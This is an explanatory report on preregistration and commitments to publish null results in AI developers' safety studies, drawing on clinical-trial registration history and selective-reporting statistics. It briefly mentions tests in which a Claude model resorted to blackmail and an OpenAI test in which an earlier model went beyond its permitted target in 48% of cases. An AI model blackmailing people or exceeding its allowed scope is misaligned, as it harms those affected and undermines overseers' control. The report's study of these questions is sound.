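# Preregistration and Commitments to Publish Null Results in AI Developers' Safety Studies

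## What preregistration is, and what counts as a developer-run safety study

Preregistration means recording a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, with a date, before anyone knows the results. A publication commitment is a promise, also made beforehand, to publish the results whatever they are. Medicine adopted both for clinical trials because disappointing trials so often went unpublished, and psychology took up preregistration later, when many of its published findings failed to hold up in repeat experiments. Researchers now propose both practices for artificial intelligence, where the companies that train the leading models (developers) also run many of the safety studies of those models. A developer that studies its own product decides what to test, how to test it and which findings to publish. Choosing which studies, outcomes or analyses to publish because of what they showed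 is called selective reporting, and it can mislead readers even when every published sentence is true.

### An invented study, from idea to publication

Suppose a developer is about to release a new language model, and its safety team wants to know whether the model makes it easier for people without training in biology to plan laboratory work that could contribute to a weapon. The developer first decides whether to study this at all. It could conclude that the new model is too similar to the last one to justify an expensive experiment, and outsiders would never learn that anyone had considered running one.

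The team recruits 40 volunteers. Twenty get the model and a web browser, and twenty get the browser alone. The team can provide the model with its safeguards on, so that the model refuses many questions, or an earlier version without them. It can give the volunteers an afternoon or two weeks. It also has to choose what to measure, and it picks three outcomes: the grade out of 100 that biologists give each written plan, how many of 15 necessary steps each volunteer got right, and how long the work took.

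The group with the model averages 41 points on the overall grade against 36 for the other group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On the step count, the group with the model is clearly ahead, with nine correct steps against six. Three volunteers in that group barely used the model, and excluding them would widen both gaps. The team must therefore decide which measure to treat as the main result, whether to exclude the three volunteers, and how large a gap should count as help.

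The natural place to write up the study is the model report, the document a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards (many companies call it a system card). The developer could give both measures there, or only the overall grade. It could also relabel the exercise a pilot and leave it out, or hold it back for an academic paper a year after launch. Suppose the developer includes just one line, reporting that a controlled study of 40 people found no statistically significant benefit from the model. That line is accurate, but readers cannot tell that the developer could have written a different, equally accurate one.

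Real developers face the same choices, and some disclose them. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explained that it tests several snapshots of a model during training. It may skip laborious studies, such as trials with human participants, for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its view of the risk. For some tests it used an earlier version without safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores. It also plans to retire a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that evade screening, because it now doubts that the scores reflect anything biologically real.

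One disclosure in the card shows how a result can depend on which version of a test the developer uses. Anthropic had updated its version of a virology exam. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on the new version and 0.56 on the old one, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55 on the new version and 0.59 on the old one. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and all four scores are far above the human experts' average of 0.221, so the choice of version made no difference here. But if the danger threshold had been 0.57, only Mythos 5 would have crossed it on the new version, and only Opus 5 on the old one.

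This kind of openness covers only what the developer chooses to mention. In *PREP-Eval*, a proposed protocol for AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues examined recent system cards from some of the largest developers. They found very little about why the companies had chosen the tests they reported, or whether they had run others and left them out.

### The terms

A preregistration fixes many of these choices in advance. Carro and colleagues describe it as a planning document that researchers upload to a time-stamped repository before they collect or inspect any data. The invented safety team would have uploaded a page naming the step count as its main measure before testing its first volunteer. The analysis plan is the part of the preregistration that fixes the outcomes, the statistics and the rule for drawing a conclusion, for example "we will compare the average step counts of the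 two groups and treat a gap of two steps or more as evidence of help". A registry is a dated, searchable list of preregistrations, either public or held by a trusted third party. An outsider could use it to see that a developer had begun six studies of biological risk in a year and ask about the two it never published. Few people who test AI for safety do any of this, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions change measured safety, describes preregistration in the field as "virtually non-existent".

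Researchers fix a confirmatory analysis before they see the data, as with the planned comparison of step counts. They choose an exploratory analysis afterwards, and it might show that the model mainly helped volunteers who typed long questions. Exploration lets researchers find things they were not looking for, and Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, insist that preregistration does not favor either kind of analysis. Its purpose is to keep readers from mistaking a pattern that researchers found afterwards for one they predicted.

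The reason is partly arithmetic. The standard statistical test yields a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. If no effect exists, a single test therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive, and twenty independent tests have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one. A reader who sees only the significant result cannot interpret it without knowing how many tests the researchers ran.

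P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until the p-value falls below the threshold for significance. A developer might rerun a test of a new safeguard with different prompts and a different automatic grader until the improvement was significant. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that rerunning such an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, and that the paper won't show the abandoned versions. Vaccaro also ran a simulation that tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a later estimate, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and data-cleaning rule. Depending on the combination, a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, no anchoring or an effect in the opposite direction. Anchoring is not a safety property, so the simulation doesn't measure how much safety results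 would vary, but developers' tests involve most of the same choices.

Hypothesizing after the results are known (HARKing) is presenting a pattern found in the data as the hypothesis the study set out to test. For example, a team might notice that its model refuses fewer harmful requests in Welsh, then write the paper as if it had planned to study language from the start. This need not be dishonest, since people who have seen an outcome can sincerely misremember having predicted it, as Nosek and colleagues describe.

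Outcome switching is reporting a different main outcome from the planned one without saying so. The invented developer does this if its plan named the step count as the main outcome and its model report leads with the overall grade. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026) caution in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* that a mismatch between plan and report does not by itself prove bias. Whether it indicates bias depends on when and why the researchers made the change, and whether they disclosed it. OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed a change it made after publishing the system card for its model GPT-6 Astra. It updated some of its tests of whether the model behaves as intended, added a note about the update, and reported the model's performance on the new versions in an appendix.

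A null result is one that does not show the effect the study looked for, such as no difference in grades between volunteers who used the model and those who did not. Publication bias occurs when a study's results affect whether it is published at all. For example, a developer might write up four safeguards that worked but not three that failed. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) notes that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, and points to pressures also found in other sciences: journals reject such papers, writing them takes time, and few people cite them. A developer also has a commercial stake in the results, and which result it would rather not see depends on the kind of study.

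### Four kinds of study, and what the developer hopes to find

In this report, a study is developer-run when the developer controls its design and publication, even if outsiders do part of the work. For example, the biosecurity group SecureBio and two consultancies helped build the long virology tasks in Anthropic's system card, but Anthropic published the results itself.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something harmful, such as help make a weapon or break into computers. Many involve only the model. Anthropic had set 0.80 as the score worth noting on two virology tasks, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other.

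Human uplift studies measure the difference a model makes to what people can do, as in the invented example. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, describes the usual design, in which one group works with AI tools and a control group has only basic internet access. OpenAI's 2024 trial of 50 experts and 50 students found at most mild uplift, according to the survey of such studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The word "uplift" implies improvement, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out, but people can also do worse with a model than without one.

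Tests of safeguards and alignment methods check whether something the developer built works. A safeguard might be a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and an alignment method is a way of training a model to act as its developer intends. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol running without the safeguards of the public product.

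Studies of effects on users examine, for example, whether people who talk to a chatbot every day become lonelier. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a position paper, argues that companies put off addressing harms to users' development longest because these harms appear slowly and are hard to trace to a cause.

| Kind of study | Question | Welcome result | Unwelcome result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Can the model do something harmful? | Null: it cannot | Positive: it can |
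| Human uplift study (harmful task) | Do people do better with the model? | Null: no difference | Positive: they do better |
| Test of a safeguard or alignment method | Does it reduce bad behavior? | Positive: it does | Null: no difference |
| Study of effects on users | Does use cause harm? | Null: no harm found | Positive: harm found |

A developer testing for dangerous abilities welcomes a null result, because it removes a reason to delay the release or pay for more protection. The developer dislikes a null result only when it is testing its own safeguard or training method, just as a drug company dislikes finding no evidence that its drug works. Drug companies can also have reason to hide a positive finding. Carro and colleagues recall that drug developers frequently buried or minimized evidence of side effects, along with evidence that a drug did nothing.

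A demand to publish null results is therefore different from a demand to publish unwelcome ones. A developer could keep a promise to publish every null result by releasing the tests that found no dangerous abilities and withholding the tests that found some. The promise would make it publish unwelcome results only when a test showed that a safeguard had failed. Reformers who copy the demand from medicine unchanged would get more of the results that developers already like to publish.

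Careless work also tends to produce null results in tests for danger. A careless drug trial hurts the company because it tends to miss a real benefit, whereas a developer whose careless safety study misses a real danger gets the answer it hoped for. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that control group members in uplift studies may encounter AI in an ordinary search engine or use a commercial chatbot after hours, either of which would shrink the measured difference between groups. For tests on the model alone, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating the score as a lower bound, since someone with better prompts might get better performance from the same model.

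Developers do publish unwelcome results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra opens by reporting that the model was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework, and that the company had strengthened its protections accordingly. Anthropic wrote that its model Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon. Such findings harm a developer, though they also advertise a powerful product, so the table shows a developer's main incentive rather than a rule about how it behaves. An outsider also cannot tell from two admissions how many similar findings the companies did not publish.

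### Two separate remedies

Registration shows that a study exists and what the researchers planned, while a publication commitment obliges them to release the results. If the hypothetical developer had registered its study without promising to publish, outsiders would have known about the 40 volunteers and the step count. They could have asked why no result had appeared, but the developer could have declined to answer. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* rates preregistration without disclosure of outcomes as weak protection against selective reporting.

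If the developer had promised to publish everything but registered nothing, outsiders could not have checked the promise because they would have had no list of its studies. The developer could also have published the study and led with whichever measure looked better. Neither preregistration nor a commitment to publish constrains the developer's initial choice of whether to run the study.

Medical ethics treats preregistration and publishing null results as separate duties. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) requires researchers to register a study in a public database before they recruit the first participant. A separate paragraph requires them to make negative and inconclusive results public as well as positive ones. Proposals for AI do not always include both duties. *PREP-Eval* has evaluators register a plan before collecting data and complete the entry with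 a final report that explains any departures from it. But Carro and colleagues allow both documents to stay private or go only to a trusted third party, so a developer could follow the protocol fully without publishing anything.

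## How developers' findings are filtered before publication

A developer can keep a finding from the public by leaving the question unstudied, stopping a study partway, holding back a finished one, choosing the outcome or benchmark after seeing the scores, or softening the wording. Registration would expose only some of these choices. Much of the public evidence about such choices concerns one company, OpenAI, and its research into economic and social effects, while very little concerns tests of dangerous abilities.

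### The question never studied

Preregistration and promises to publish do not cover studies that a developer never plans, such as one on whether its chatbot makes teenagers lonelier. Outsiders can notice these gaps only by listing the questions they consider important and comparing that list with what the developer has published.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research with the help of a language model. They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks that appear once people use a product, such as misinformation, persuasion, copyright violations and errors in medical settings.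 After dividing the credit for joint papers, they counted 67 matching papers from the companies, about 4% of corporate output. Only six dealt with behavioral risks such as flattery and persuasion, and none covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

The universities did little better, at 6%. They don't sell chatbots, so commercial self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, and Strauss and colleagues also blame a preoccupation with catastrophic future risks. The pattern across topics is more suggestive than the total. The companies published 24 papers on hallucinations and coding errors to the universities' 28, well above their usual share, but only 8 on misinformation to the universities' 53. They may have more reason to study coding errors because paying customers notice them, whereas misinformation mostly hurts other people. However, the count comes from a keyword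 search, which misses papers that use different words, and it leaves out system cards and everything published since March 2025.

If a company does not study how its product affects people, outsiders often can't do it instead, because only the company has the records of what users ask and how the model replies. According to Strauss and colleagues, academics who get access through a partnership typically work under tight limits and need the company's approval to publish.

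Counts of published work also can't show whether a missing study was never run or was run and withheld by the developer. The same problem affects the AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as browsing and shopping for a user). *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (University of Cambridge, 2026) reports that developers disclose no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and provide no data from third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four have any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself.

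Leon Staufer, who led the survey, explains that many developers document the underlying language model but say little about the agent built on it. A missing result could therefore mean that the developer relied on its tests of the model, that it tested nothing, or that it tested the agent and disliked what it found. A registry would reveal the last of these only if the developer had registered the test before running it, and if registration is voluntary, a developer that expects bad results can choose not to register.

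### The study stopped and the result held back

Registration is more useful once a study has begun, because outsiders can ask about an entry that still has no result a year later. Without a registry, they mostly learn about abandoned studies from journalists, who hear about them from anonymous staff.

On April 30, 2026, the *New York Times* published Jasmine Sun's essay "The A.I. Fear Keeping Silicon Valley Up at Night". It draws on more than 50 interviews, as Sun explains in *notes on AI, labor, and China*, on jasmi.news. The political commentator Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, recounts its passage on OpenAI's research. Several people told Sun that Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, had killed or sidelined projects on five subjects:

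- the environmental impact of AI
- the gender gap in the use of ChatGPT
- the gap in use between cities and the countryside
- the way ChatGPT steers people's career decisions
- long-run economic forecasts

All of these sources were anonymous, but Lehane told Sun on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." Saunders notes that Lehane did not deny dropping some kinds of research, but presented this as a preference about method. The anonymous sources described a blunter rule, under which OpenAI would release nothing about a problem until it had a solution.

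Saunders, a critic of the company, concludes that OpenAI is suppressing research, which goes further than the reporting does. The claim that Lehane "killed or sidelined" the projects could refer to finished studies that went unpublished or to proposals that never collected any data. Saunders concedes that nobody has said publicly what any of the five projects found, and that long-run forecasts about such a young technology may be premature.

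The gender gap is a puzzling item on the list, because OpenAI had already published on it. In September 2025 the company reported that men may have made up as much as 80% of users in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, but that by June 2025 women were using it slightly more than men. Axios notes in *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) that OpenAI had guessed users' gender from their names, a rough method. The sidelined project might have repeated that work or reached a less flattering answer. A dated registry entry stating the project's question and method would let outsiders see whether it overlapped with the published work.

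Sun's essay followed a December 2025 *Wired* story about OpenAI's economists. *Wired* reported that the company had become what Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* called "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, and that at least two employees had left over it. One was Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher. Sources told *Wired* that Cunningham wrote in his farewell message about a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Other anonymous sources said OpenAI preferred to highlight good news, such as a finding that its tools save users 40 to 60 minutes a day, over findings about lost jobs.

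eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) gives the company's replies. In an internal message that *Wired* saw, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. But Kwon added that OpenAI was more than a research institution, and that because it puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team's work covers disruption as well as benefits. The company also runs an Economic Research Exchange, through which its economists support selected outside researchers in what OpenAI calls "bold, independent inquiry".

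Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until October 2024, has complained about publishing limits under his own name. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that so many people now reviewed the company's output that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics" that mattered. But he also cited a wish for more independence and called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work. Fortune (2024) reported that responsibility for his team's economists passed to Chatterji when he left. Chatterji reports to Lehane, according to Gizmodo's summary of the *Wired* story. Lehane, whose job is to protect the company's political standing, thus oversees the people who study whether its product eliminates jobs. That is a conflict of interest, though it does not prove that anyone suppressed a result.

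The statements from named people and the message that *Wired* saw show that OpenAI weighs the consequences for itself before it publishes, and that at least one senior researcher found its review burdensome. The more serious claims, about particular projects and a bias against bad news, rest on anonymous sources. Nobody in these accounts identifies a finished study with a known, unwelcome result that OpenAI refused to release. All of the disputed work is economic and social research, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI hides tests of dangerous abilities.

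Anonymity is a weak reason to dismiss the claims, because staff have good reason to want it. Sun told Truex in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* that many people in the industry want to speak about the risks they see but work for companies that restrict what they can say. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The three dispute this and warn of a "chilling" effect on colleagues, according to Dent (2026) in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Whoever is right, outsiders should not have to rely on leaks to learn that a study exists. A registry would let them find out without any employee having to take a risk.

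Companies also hold back research to stay ahead of competitors. Strauss and colleagues found signs of a general fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, and the fall was especially steep at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A six-month delay does less damage than permanent secrecy, but the developer may have replaced the model by the time the paper appears.

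### The outcome or benchmark chosen afterwards

Preregistration is best suited to catching p-hacking and outcome switching, because readers can compare the report with the plan. Developers seldom publish their plans, so outsiders have had almost no chance to catch a switch, and the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that switching is rare. It is still possible to calculate how much freedom a developer has to choose which results to report.

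Suppose a safety team analyzes a useless safeguard in ten independent ways, and each analysis has a 5% chance of making it look effective. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 60 analyses, it is 95%. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, which lowers these figures, but a team that can rerun an automated test for pennies can run more than ten.

A developer testing a model for danger hopes to find no effect, and repeated testing is even more likely to give it the result it wants than it is for a researcher hoping to find one. Suppose the model does help people with a dangerous task, and the developer runs five independent tests. Researchers often design a study to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the size they care about. If each test has this power, the chance that all five detect the danger is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The developer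 therefore has a 67% chance of getting at least one test that found no significant effect, and it can include only that test in the model report.

| Independent tests | Chance that a useless safeguard passes at least one | Chance that a dangerous model passes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% |

The right-hand column is higher because researchers conventionally accept a 20% risk of missing a real effect but only a 5% risk of announcing a false one. This convention suits safety tests badly because missing a danger is the more dangerous mistake, whereas a drug company has to prove that its product works. Small studies are even more likely to miss a real effect. If each test has only a 50% chance of detecting the danger, a developer that runs three tests has an 88% chance of getting at least one reassuring result.

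Filtering changes how much a published null result should reassure a reader. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is dangerous. If the developer ran a single test with 80% power and would have published the result either way, a null result should lower that estimate to about 17%. If the developer ran five such tests and would have published any null result it got, the estimate should fall only to about 40%. The published sentence could be identical in both cases, so the reader needs to know how many tests the developer ran, which a complete registry would show.

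A developer could still get around the registry by privately running all five tests as informal pilots, then registering a fresh run of only the one that gave a favorable result. If that test had missed the danger because of a design weakness, such as a poor prompt, the registered run would probably miss it again.

### The wording softened

A developer can also publish an unwelcome result but make it hard to notice. In August 2026, OpenAI released a 69-page report on how companies use ChatGPT, centered on the idea of a "frontier gap" between businesses that have embraced AI and those falling behind. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question*, found a null result in a small table about halfway through the report. Companies whose staff used ChatGPT more did not have significantly higher revenue per employee after the researchers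 controlled for other factors.

A correction to the article makes this much less damaging than it sounds. The revenue figures date from before the employees began using ChatGPT, so they could not have shown whether the product raises revenue. They show only that high-earning companies did not go on to use it more heavily than others. Forlini more usefully asks why OpenAI did not extend the comparison to later revenue. A footnote discloses that two of the five authors were academics whom OpenAI had paid as contractors, and Forlini wonders whether the team found more than it published.

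A registered plan would have partly resolved this by showing whether the researchers had intended to measure revenue after adoption. If the plan had listed revenue as a main outcome, readers could have objected to its placement in a minor table. If the plan had never mentioned revenue, they could have treated the table as a side analysis that the researchers reported for completeness.

Registration has less control over how developers describe their results. In the invented study of 40 volunteers, those with the model got an average of nine steps right, and the others got six. The developer could call this "a modest difference on one of three measures" or "a 50% improvement". A registry can't decide between these descriptions, but the study's plan counted a gap of two or more steps as evidence that the model helped. Readers who have the plan can apply that rule themselves instead of relying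 on the developer's description, but only if the developer also publishes the two averages.

### Innocent reasons for silence

Much unpublished safety research probably stays unpublished for mundane reasons. Writing a paper takes weeks that a researcher could spend on the next experiment, and many internal results are small improvements to a known method. Some work is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can do good or harm. For instance, a full account of how testers got around a safeguard would help others do the same. Other work would reveal trade secrets. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly, began as a way to make AI behave as intended and later helped make chatbots a commercial success. Developers therefore have some reason to hesitate before publishing similar methods that rivals could use.

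An outsider with enough information could partly distinguish selective reporting from other reasons for not publishing, such as lack of time. If a developer abandons a third of its write-ups because its staff are busy, it should abandon about the same share of those with reassuring results as of those with alarming ones. If it abandoned mostly alarming ones, lack of time would be an unlikely explanation. Checking this would require a list of every study begun and its results, which the developer could show to a trusted third party if not to the public.

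Dual-use caution is harder to judge because it applies mainly to tests that find a dangerous ability. Tests that find none usually leave little that is hazardous to describe. Even an honest developer that withheld every hazardous study would therefore publish a disproportionate share of reassuring results. Developers can usually avoid this bias by publishing the conclusion without the method, since knowing that a model crossed a danger threshold is of little use to an attacker.

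People who want developers to share more safety research argue that secrecy leads rivals to repeat the same work, or to release models without a protection that already exists. Developers can answer that publishing invites bad publicity. Anthropic drew hostile headlines in 2025 after publishing tests in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail, while companies that had published nothing similar did not. Developers could spread protective methods without that publicity by exchanging findings privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But private exchange would not help a regulator or a customer judge how risky a model is.

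According to Sun's anonymous sources, OpenAI has a rule to release nothing about a problem until there is a solution. This resembles a practice in computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program often give its maker time to fix it, commonly 90 days, before they tell the public. The deadline makes that practice defensible, because the public eventually learns of the flaw even if the maker hasn't fixed it. The rule that Sun's sources described has no deadline. Some of the effects that OpenAI's economists study, such as job losses, may have no solution that a company can provide, so under such a rule the findings could stay private indefinitely.

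## What registration did for clinical trials

Drug companies once decided which trials to publish, as AI developers now do with safety studies. From 2004, journal editors, the US Congress and public campaigners took away much of that freedom. Under the resulting system, a company registers a trial and its main outcome before enrolling the first patient, posts the results by a deadline, and risks penalties if it fails to do so. Outsiders can now count the missing results, but many companies and universities still post late or never. Limited evidence suggests that registration led to more honest reporting in published papers.

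### The trials doctors never saw

To win approval to sell a drug, a company has to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the trials it ran, so the FDA's files include trials that never appeared in a journal. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used those files to check the published record on 12 antidepressants. It covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients and compared the FDA's verdict on each trial with what had appeared in print.

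The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Three of these were published as negative or questionable, 22 were not published, and 11 were published in a way that, in the opinion of Turner and colleagues, made the outcome look positive. A doctor who read every published paper would have seen 51 trials, 94% of them apparently positive, whereas the FDA considered 51% of all 74 trials positive. The published papers also exaggerated the drugs' average effect by 32%.

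Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing papers or journals had rejected them. An AI developer decides what goes in its own model report, so it is responsible for any study left out. The antidepressant trials also show a weakness in private registration, which the *PREP-Eval* protocol would allow for AI evaluations. The FDA had a nearly ideal private registry, with a list of the trials and their results. This helped it decide which drugs to approve, but doctors choosing among the approved drugs still read a misleading selection of the trials.

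Companies also hid evidence of harm. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) recounts that in 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit over suppressed trial results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children.

### Who supplied which part

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals, including the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, would consider a trial for publication only if its researchers had registered it publicly by the time they enrolled the first patient. The rule applied to trials starting from July 2005. The editors had no legal power over drug companies, but the companies wanted their trials published in journals that doctors read.

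In *Update on Trials Registration*, the journal editors De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) listed 20 items that every registry entry had to contain, including the treatment, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome, which is the main measure the trial sets out to test. Researchers also had to specify when they would measure that outcome, for example "blood pressure at 12 months". Otherwise, a company could measure blood pressure at 3, 6 and 12 months and report whichever result looked best. The editors also warned against uninformative entries, because some companies had identified their drug only as "investigational drug".

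The editors' current policy, ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, requires 24 items of information in each registration and rejects entries hidden from the public. The editors also consider registration after the fact useless for preventing selective reporting. *An update on the requirements of ICMJE's clinical trial registration policy* reports that researchers and companies had feared the rule would be burdensome and stifle competition, but that the response was "overwhelming".

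Most American entries went into ClinicalTrials.gov, a free public registry that the US National Library of Medicine opened in 2000. The registry keeps earlier versions of each entry, so outsiders can see whether and when a company changed a trial's main outcome.

Journals could do little about a company that never submitted a paper. Congress addressed this in Section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA 801). The law requires companies and researchers to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the trial's primary completion date, the day they take the last measurement of the main outcome. The duty covers positive and negative results and applies even if the product never reaches the market, according to *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) by the law firm Foley & Lardner. But the government took almost ten years to write the detailed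 regulations, and the first results under them were not due until January 2018.

| | Journals' rule (2005) | US law (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials covered | Trials that assign people to a health-related treatment | Trials of FDA-regulated products, except the earliest safety and feasibility studies |
| Registration | By the first patient's enrollment | Within 21 days of the first patient's enrollment |
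| Main outcome | Named in the entry | Named in the entry |
| Results | No deadline | In the registry within a year |
| Penalty | The journal refuses the paper | Fines of more than $10,000 a day |

In 2013 the physician Ben Goldacre and several partner organizations launched the AllTrials campaign, which publicly presses researchers to register every trial and report every result, including those of old trials that the law doesn't cover. In 2015 the World Health Organization also called for the release of all trial results. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, welcomed the statement but argued that somebody had to audit compliance. A team at the University of Oxford now does this on an AllTrials website, the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which lists overdue trials by sponsor (the company or institution responsible). The team began this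 work because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease for signs that registration had changed what researchers report. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded all of them. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

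Researchers publish nearly all trials of this size whatever they find, so missing papers probably don't explain the change. Researchers' earlier freedom to choose the main outcome might explain it. Seven of the 30 earlier papers never specified a main outcome, whereas all 25 later papers did. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If researchers had been free to present that measure as the main outcome, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

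Other things also changed around 2000, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show that registration caused the decline, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that it did. They note that ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to show a benefit. The Institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

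Kaplan and Irvin's study also provides little evidence about the effect of registering before the first patient enrolls. They counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had received their first funding before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many had probably enrolled patients before they registered.

Large trials also often fail to show a significant benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) covers 120 very large trials, of which only 33 significantly favored the new treatment on the main outcome. Some of the later heart trials would probably have produced null results whatever the registration rules.

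### Outcomes switched after registration

A registry entry exposes a switched outcome only if somebody compares it with the paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They checked each paper against a plan or registry entry from before the trial began. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the trial's authors disclosed the change.

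Even by this lenient standard, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had at least one discrepancy. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without telling readers that these were new.

The 87% figure overstates the problem, because a trial counted even if it left out only one secondary outcome. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a planned main outcome, which is more serious. The project did not try to establish motives, but an earlier review it cites found some evidence of bias. Eight studies in that review examined how switching outcomes affected statistical significance, and switching favored significant results in half of the trials.

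Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, although all five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to disclose such changes. Journals that would refuse an unregistered trial were thus much less strict about whether authors had followed the registered plan. Checking is also laborious, and took the team between one and seven hours per trial.

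The team departed from its own plan too, adding two outcomes at the end of the project. It disclosed both, so readers can judge them as late additions.

### Late results and rare penalties

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) identified 4,209 registered trials whose results were due under the 2007 law as of September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them (41%) and either on time or late for 2,686 (64%).

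Companies were better than universities and other non-industry sponsors at reporting on time, with about three times the odds after adjustment for other factors. But once a trial was overdue, a company's results were more likely than other sponsors' to stay missing. The US government had the worst record, reporting 31% of its own trials on time. Sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few, which suggests that inexperience and poor organization explain much of the failure. Large AI developers would have less of an excuse for such problems.

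At the time, the maximum fine was $12,103 a day per trial, or about $4.4 million a year. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion, and they found no record that it had fined anyone. The agency told them that it preferred voluntary compliance. In 2024, in response to a petition from the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, it agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but declined to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

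The FDA became more active in 2026, sending reminders on March 30 to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results or had not cleared quality control. The FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. That implies a reporting rate of about 70%, compared with 64% in 2019, but the two figures may not be comparable because the FDA did not state which years it had examined.

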